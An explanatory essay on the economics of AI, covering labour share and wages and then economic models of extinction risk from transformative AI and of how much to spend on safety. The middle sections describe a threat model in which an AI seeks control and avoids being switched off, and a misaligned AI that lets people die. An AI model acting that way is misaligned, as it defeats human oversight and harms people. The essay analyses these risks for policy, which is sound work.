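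AI can narrow pay gaps among workers while increasing the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which skilled workers receive 40, an equal number of unskilled workers 20 and owners 40. AI then raises output to 110, with 34 for the skilled, 22 for the unskilled and 54 for the owners. Skilled workers now earn about 1.5 times as much as unskilled workers, down from twice as much, but the labour share has fallen from 60 to 51 per cent. Whether overall inequality rises depends on who owns the capital, and ownership is usually much more concentrated than pay.

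Wages can still rise when the labour share falls, because the average wage equals the labour share times output per hour. It rises whenever output per hour grows by a larger proportion than the share shrinks. In Prettner's 2019 model the two changes cancel exactly, so the wage stays constant. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. For the United States, they estimate that a 1 per cent fall in the share raises wages by 2.4 per cent, and they credit the falling share with about 16 per cent of real wage growth from 1954 to 2019. They also find that a lower share would raise wages in all 12 industrialized countries they studied.

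These estimates have a serious weakness: they depend on the units in which Autor and Kausik measure capital, which should make no difference to wages. In the simplest case of their formula, a 1 per cent fall in the labour share changes wages by λ · ln(k) − 1 per cent, where λ is the labour share and k is capital per hour worked. With a labour share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, wages rise by about 2.2 per cent. If one counts the same capital in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2 and wages fall by about 2 per cent. Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets, and they say that wages would fall if firms reduced the labour share by using market power.

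Their more general point, that wages can rise while the labour share falls, does not depend on these estimates. Ray and Mookherjee reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Growth, Automation, and the Long Run Share of Labor*. In their model, the labour share tends to zero as capital accumulates, because people can keep buying more machines but cannot make copies of themselves. Machines displace workers gradually, and real wages could keep rising throughout. Prettner's constant wage is therefore specific to a model in which robots are perfect replacements for workers, and automation could turn out better for workers than that model implies.

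Recent evidence from firms is also more encouraging. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) studied more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Successful firms may be more likely to adopt AI, so a simple comparison could overstate its effect. To avoid this, the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. They found that adopting AI raised firms' output per worker by 4 per cent without reducing their employment, and that workers in these firms earned higher wages. The productivity gains went mainly to medium and large firms.

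This is good evidence that AI has not yet caused large job losses in the firms that use it, but it is compatible with the regional study. If output per worker rises by 4 per cent and pay by 2 per cent, workers are better off but receive a smaller share of output. Aldasoro and colleagues also limit their finding to the short run. Firms that adopt AI may keep their staff partly by winning customers from competitors, and any jobs those competitors cut would not appear in the adopters' employment figures.

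## How much extinction risk from AI is worth taking?

Robots and today's AI replace people in only some tasks. Transformative AI would do every economically valuable task better than humans and could fully automate labour. Growiec and Prettner cite forecasts of its arrival that range from 2027 to 2047. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for the growth such an AI might bring, and how much it would be worth paying to remove that risk.

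They put both questions to a "benevolent social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who wants whatever is best for people as a whole. Economists use this planner to work out what a society should do, which may be very different from what it will do.

### Four steps to extinction

In the April 2026 version of the paper, Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four probabilities:

- p1: transformative AI arrives within a given period.
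- p2: it takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p3: it is misaligned, meaning that its goals do not match the long-run flourishing of humanity.
- p4: it is aligned at first but not corrigible, so it fails to correct its goals as new facts emerge or to keep them stable as it improves itself.

Extinction, or the permanent loss of human control over the future, can follow from misalignment or, later on, from a lack of corrigibility:

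p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1−p3)·p4.

If each probability is 0.5, the first term is 12.5 per cent and the second 6.25 per cent, so p(doom) is about 19 per cent.

A misaligned AI could kill people without being hostile. Its goal might cover most of what people consume but leave out something they need to live, such as fresh water. Providing water would use up resources without serving the goal, so the AI would provide none. An AI that isn't corrigible could do harm more slowly. It might run industries whose pollution proves deadly decades later, and still keep its original goals. AI safety researchers more often call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Growiec and Prettner assume that people can do neither after a takeover, so the AI has to correct itself.

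Two people can have a similar p(doom) and expect very different futures. With all four probabilities at 0.5, the chance of what Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, a fast-growing economy run by an aligned and corrigible AI, is only 6 per cent. If p1 is 1, p2 is 0.8 and the other two are 0.1, p(doom) is 15 per cent and the chance of cornucopia is 65 per cent. These probabilities are illustrative, because Growiec and Prettner know of no survey that asked experts about the four steps separately. Experts' estimates of p(doom) itself range from about zero to almost 100 per cent, so Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest risk a planner would accept instead of trying to estimate p(doom).

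### Why fast growth needs a takeover

In their model, production needs both physical action and instructions that direct it, and more of one is of little use without more of the other. As long as people must provide some essential instructions, they hold back growth because their number and speed are limited. Once AI can provide all the instructions, output grows in proportion to computers and robots, much as in Prettner's 2019 model, where capital alone drives growth. Computing hardware has historically grown by 20 to 30 per cent a year, and Growiec and Prettner expect the growth of an economy run by AI to approach that rate.

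Running companies, governments and armies also counts as providing instructions. People who stay in charge of these would slow everything else down, so in this model full automation requires an AI takeover. Competition would push firms to hand over control anyway, since a firm that waits for human decisions loses customers to one that does not. Growiec and Prettner also expect the AI to seek control, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without being switched off.

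### The risk a planner would accept

The planner measures well-being by

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ),

where C is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life has zero value, and θ is risk aversion, or how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. When θ is 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When θ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and well-being can never exceed 1 ÷ (θ − 1), however rich people become. After extinction it is zero.

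Suppose a takeover brings either immediate extinction or cornucopia. The highest acceptable probability of extinction is then

p = 1 − (total well-being without a takeover ÷ total well-being in cornucopia),

with future well-being discounted in both totals. In their baseline, Growiec and Prettner set risk aversion at 1.5, the discount rate at 3 per cent and growth after a takeover at 30 per cent a year. The planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28 per cent, or about 1 in 360. If extinction is certain but delayed, it must come no sooner than 196 years after the takeover. (One passage misprints the first figure as 0.0028 per cent.) Other values of risk aversion give completely different answers.

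| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

In slides from February 2026, Growiec still used 2 as the baseline and gave a limit of one in 100,000. By April the baseline was 1.5, and the limit was more than 200 times higher.

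Growiec and Prettner prefer a risk aversion above 1 because most estimates from people's actual behaviour are above 1. They concede that nobody knows whether a number estimated from how individuals spread their spending over time should also apply to humanity's decisions about extinction. They also note that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people's careers suggest unusually little fear of risk. Someone with a risk aversion of 1 could agree with the planner on every fact about AI and still accept a 45 per cent chance of human extinction.

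A planner who cares more about the future can accept a higher risk of extinction. With risk aversion at 1, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 34 per cent at a discount rate of 5 per cent to 69 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent, because a more patient planner gives more weight to the future wealth in cornucopia. Patience makes the planner less willing to accept a danger that comes later. If the danger keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the baseline planner never accepts the AI.

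The calculation leaves out the faster growth that AI under human control could bring. Growiec and Prettner write that such AI would raise growth somewhat, but they assume that without a takeover the economy grows at only the historical rate of 1.75 per cent. If controlled AI could deliver 5 per cent growth, it would provide more than a third of the baseline benefit with no risk of extinction in this model. Their results imply that the acceptable risk of going on to a takeover would then be about 0.17 per cent.

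### How rich people already are

The baseline result also depends on the starting value of C. Growiec and Prettner say they use today's consumption, and their results imply a value of about 47,000, which looks like American consumption per person in dollars. If so, life has zero value only for somebody living on one dollar a year, which nobody could survive on.

With risk aversion at 1.5, people who consume 47,000 times the zero-value level already have 99.5 per cent of the highest well-being possible. Even unlimited growth could add less than half a per cent, so hardly any risk is worth taking. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, instead starts from the value that American policymakers place on a life, which makes a year of life worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. The starting point implied by Growiec and Prettner's results makes it worth about 430 times average consumption.

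The two limits in the first row of the next table are from their paper. Everything else in the table is a recalculation with their equations and does not appear in the paper.

| Today's consumption as a multiple of the zero-value level | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date of certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
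| 47,000 | 430 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 100 | 18 | 6% | 93 years |
| 16 | 6 | 16% | 63 years |

With Jones's value of life, the planner accepts a risk of up to about 16 per cent. Raising risk aversion to 2 lowers that limit to about 8 per cent, not to 0.001 per cent. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid transformative AI unless it were almost completely safe, but this follows only if the value of life is very high or risk aversion is much higher than in their baseline. Limits of 8 or 16 per cent are still low enough to matter, because many experts put p(doom) higher, and anyone who thinks a takeover might not happen must put the risk after a takeover above their p(doom).

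### The price of safety

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to turn a risky takeover into certain cornucopia. They do this only for a risk aversion of 1, which they regard as conservative. With the other parameters at their baseline values, people would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This result changes less with the assumptions than the acceptable risk does. If today's consumption is 100 times the zero-value level, the same formula gives about 77 per cent (again a recalculation).

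The figure is possible because the payments start at the takeover, when the economy begins to grow by 30 per cent a year. People who gave up seven eighths of their consumption would return to their old living standard within about seven years. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what people should pay now, when the economy grows by about 2 per cent a year.

Growiec and Prettner also claim that the planner would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption even on the estimate of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who puts p(doom) below 0.01 per cent. To match his figure, they set p1 at 50 per cent and the other three probabilities at 1 per cent. But their price calculation assumes that AI has already arrived and taken over, which leaves a risk of about 2 per cent, some 200 times LeCun's figure. For an immediate risk of 0.01 per cent, their formula gives about 0.2 per cent of consumption.

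Even that would be nearly $40 billion a year for the United States alone. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. Spending has grown since, but the gap was so large that their main policy conclusion, that the world invests too little in AI safety, does not depend on the 10 per cent figure.

The argument depends on safety spending reducing the risk, and a price for removing the whole risk doesn't show whether it would. Jones (2025) examines this question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* His baseline assumes that the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over a decade, that spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for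 the decade. Averaged over many combinations of assumptions, the best level of spending is above 8 per cent, and in most of them it is at least 1 per cent. Spending nothing is best only when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

Jones counts only people alive today. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. He reaches much the same policy conclusion as Growiec and Prettner from more ordinary assumptions, and his argument is more convincing.

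### Eight rejections

Growiec says seven journals rejected *The Economics of p(doom)* without sending it to referees. One of them, *Futures*, which publishes research on the future, replied that the topic was outside its scope. Another journal did send the paper to referees, but also rejected it.

One objection was that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec answered that they had to be, since humanity has never lost control of a superhuman AI, and that the argument does not rely on any particular probability. The second point seems right, because anyone can compare the planner's limit with their own estimate. A referee also found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility too abstract to put into practice. Growiec replied that nobody has solved alignment yet, so there is no practical method to describe.

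Another objection was that the paper is too absolute in assuming that nobody could ever reverse a takeover. The paper argues that the AI's abilities would grow much faster than people's, so regaining control would only get harder. Still, if people could sometimes regain control, misalignment would not always end in extinction and the formula would overstate p(doom).

The paper's tone was slightly milder when it appeared in *Economic Modelling* in 2026. The abstract of the 2025 working paper called current safety efforts "vastly insufficient", while the 2026 abstract calls them "insufficient". The text still describes the underinvestment as "colossal". In the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (May 2026), the minister Andrew Leigh cited the work alongside Jones and compared such a technology to a bridge that halves travel time but has a tiny chance of collapsing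 under everyone.

### Longer lives

The best reason to accept a high risk may be that AI might help people live longer, but none of the referees' objections that Growiec reports concerned this. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. With risk aversion at 1, people should use it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a total risk of about one in three. With risk aversion at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should not use the AI at all in either case.

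The acceptable risk in Jones's analysis is much higher if AI also cures diseases. A rich person gains little from buying more, but extra years of life do not lose their value in the same way. In his slides, Jones (2025) calculates that even people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept an extinction risk of about 25 per cent if AI halved death rates. A simple example shows why the number is so large. Someone who has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, and discounts the future by another 1 per cent, values their future at about 50 good years. Halving the chance of death raises this to about 67, and a 25 per cent risk of losing everything brings the expected value back to about 50.

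Growiec and Prettner treat this as a case of AI reducing the risk of extinction from other causes, such as pandemics or asteroids, and reply that those risks are tiny compared with the risk from AI. This doesn't address Jones's point, because cancer kills millions of people without threatening humanity. Their second paper contains a better reply.

### The paradox of doom

In the working paper *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner separate two reasons to discount the future: a person's yearly risk of dying while humanity survives (m) and the yearly risk that humanity dies out (M). People who care only about their own lives discount at roughly m + M, because they would die in either case. If they care equally about their descendants, and births replace deaths so that the family line keeps a stable size, they discount at M alone, because the line ends only when humanity does.

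Curing cancer does little to extend the future for a planner who cares about the survival of family lines, because children would have carried them on anyway. Jones's calculation applies to people who want to see their own children grow up. Most people care about both, so the risk they would accept for longer lives probably lies between the two answers.

The paradox concerns M. If every year that humanity survives is worth u, and there is no other reason to discount, the whole future is worth

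u + (1−M)·u + (1−M)²·u + … = u ÷ M.

At an extinction risk of 0.2 per cent a year, this comes to 500u. Reducing the risk to 0.1 per cent doubles the value to 1,000u. At a risk of 1 per cent, the future is worth 100u, and the same 0.1-point reduction, to 0.9 per cent, adds 11 per cent. People who learn that the danger is greater than they thought therefore have less reason to pay for the same reduction. Growiec and Prettner suggest that this helps explain why societies neglect threats such as pandemics, climate change and advanced AI.

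The result is narrower than the paper's subtitle, *Acknowledging Extinction Risk Reduces the Incentive to Prevent It*. Halving the risk doubles the value of the future whether the risk starts at 0.2 or 1 per cent, so a measure that removes a fixed proportion of the danger brings the same proportional gain in both cases. The paradox also arises only if the danger persists. Suppose AI poses a single risk at the moment of takeover, after which the future is worth 500u. Removing a 10 per cent risk is then worth 50u and removing a 20 per cent risk is worth 100u, so a greater danger is a stronger reason to act. *The Economics of p(doom)* treats immediate misalignment in this way, and in that case its call for safety spending is consistent with the second paper.

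The two papers conflict more when the danger persists and prevention takes time. If a safety programme takes 50 years to start working, humanity's chance of surviving until then is 90 per cent at a yearly extinction risk of 0.2 per cent, but about 60 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent. The planner in the first paper might still pay for the programme, while people who discount as in the second might not. The second paper is purely theoretical, so it does not test whether people do become more impatient when they hear about extinction risk.

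Growiec and Prettner allow one exception, for measures that people believe will lower the risk. The exception is large because lowering the risk is the purpose of safety spending. They speculate that warnings alone could backfire, and that overcoming the paradox requires convincing people that a specific step, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities, would work. They also recommend international coordination on AI safety and binding treaties on weapons, which would commit governments to long-term goals even when their voters are impatient.
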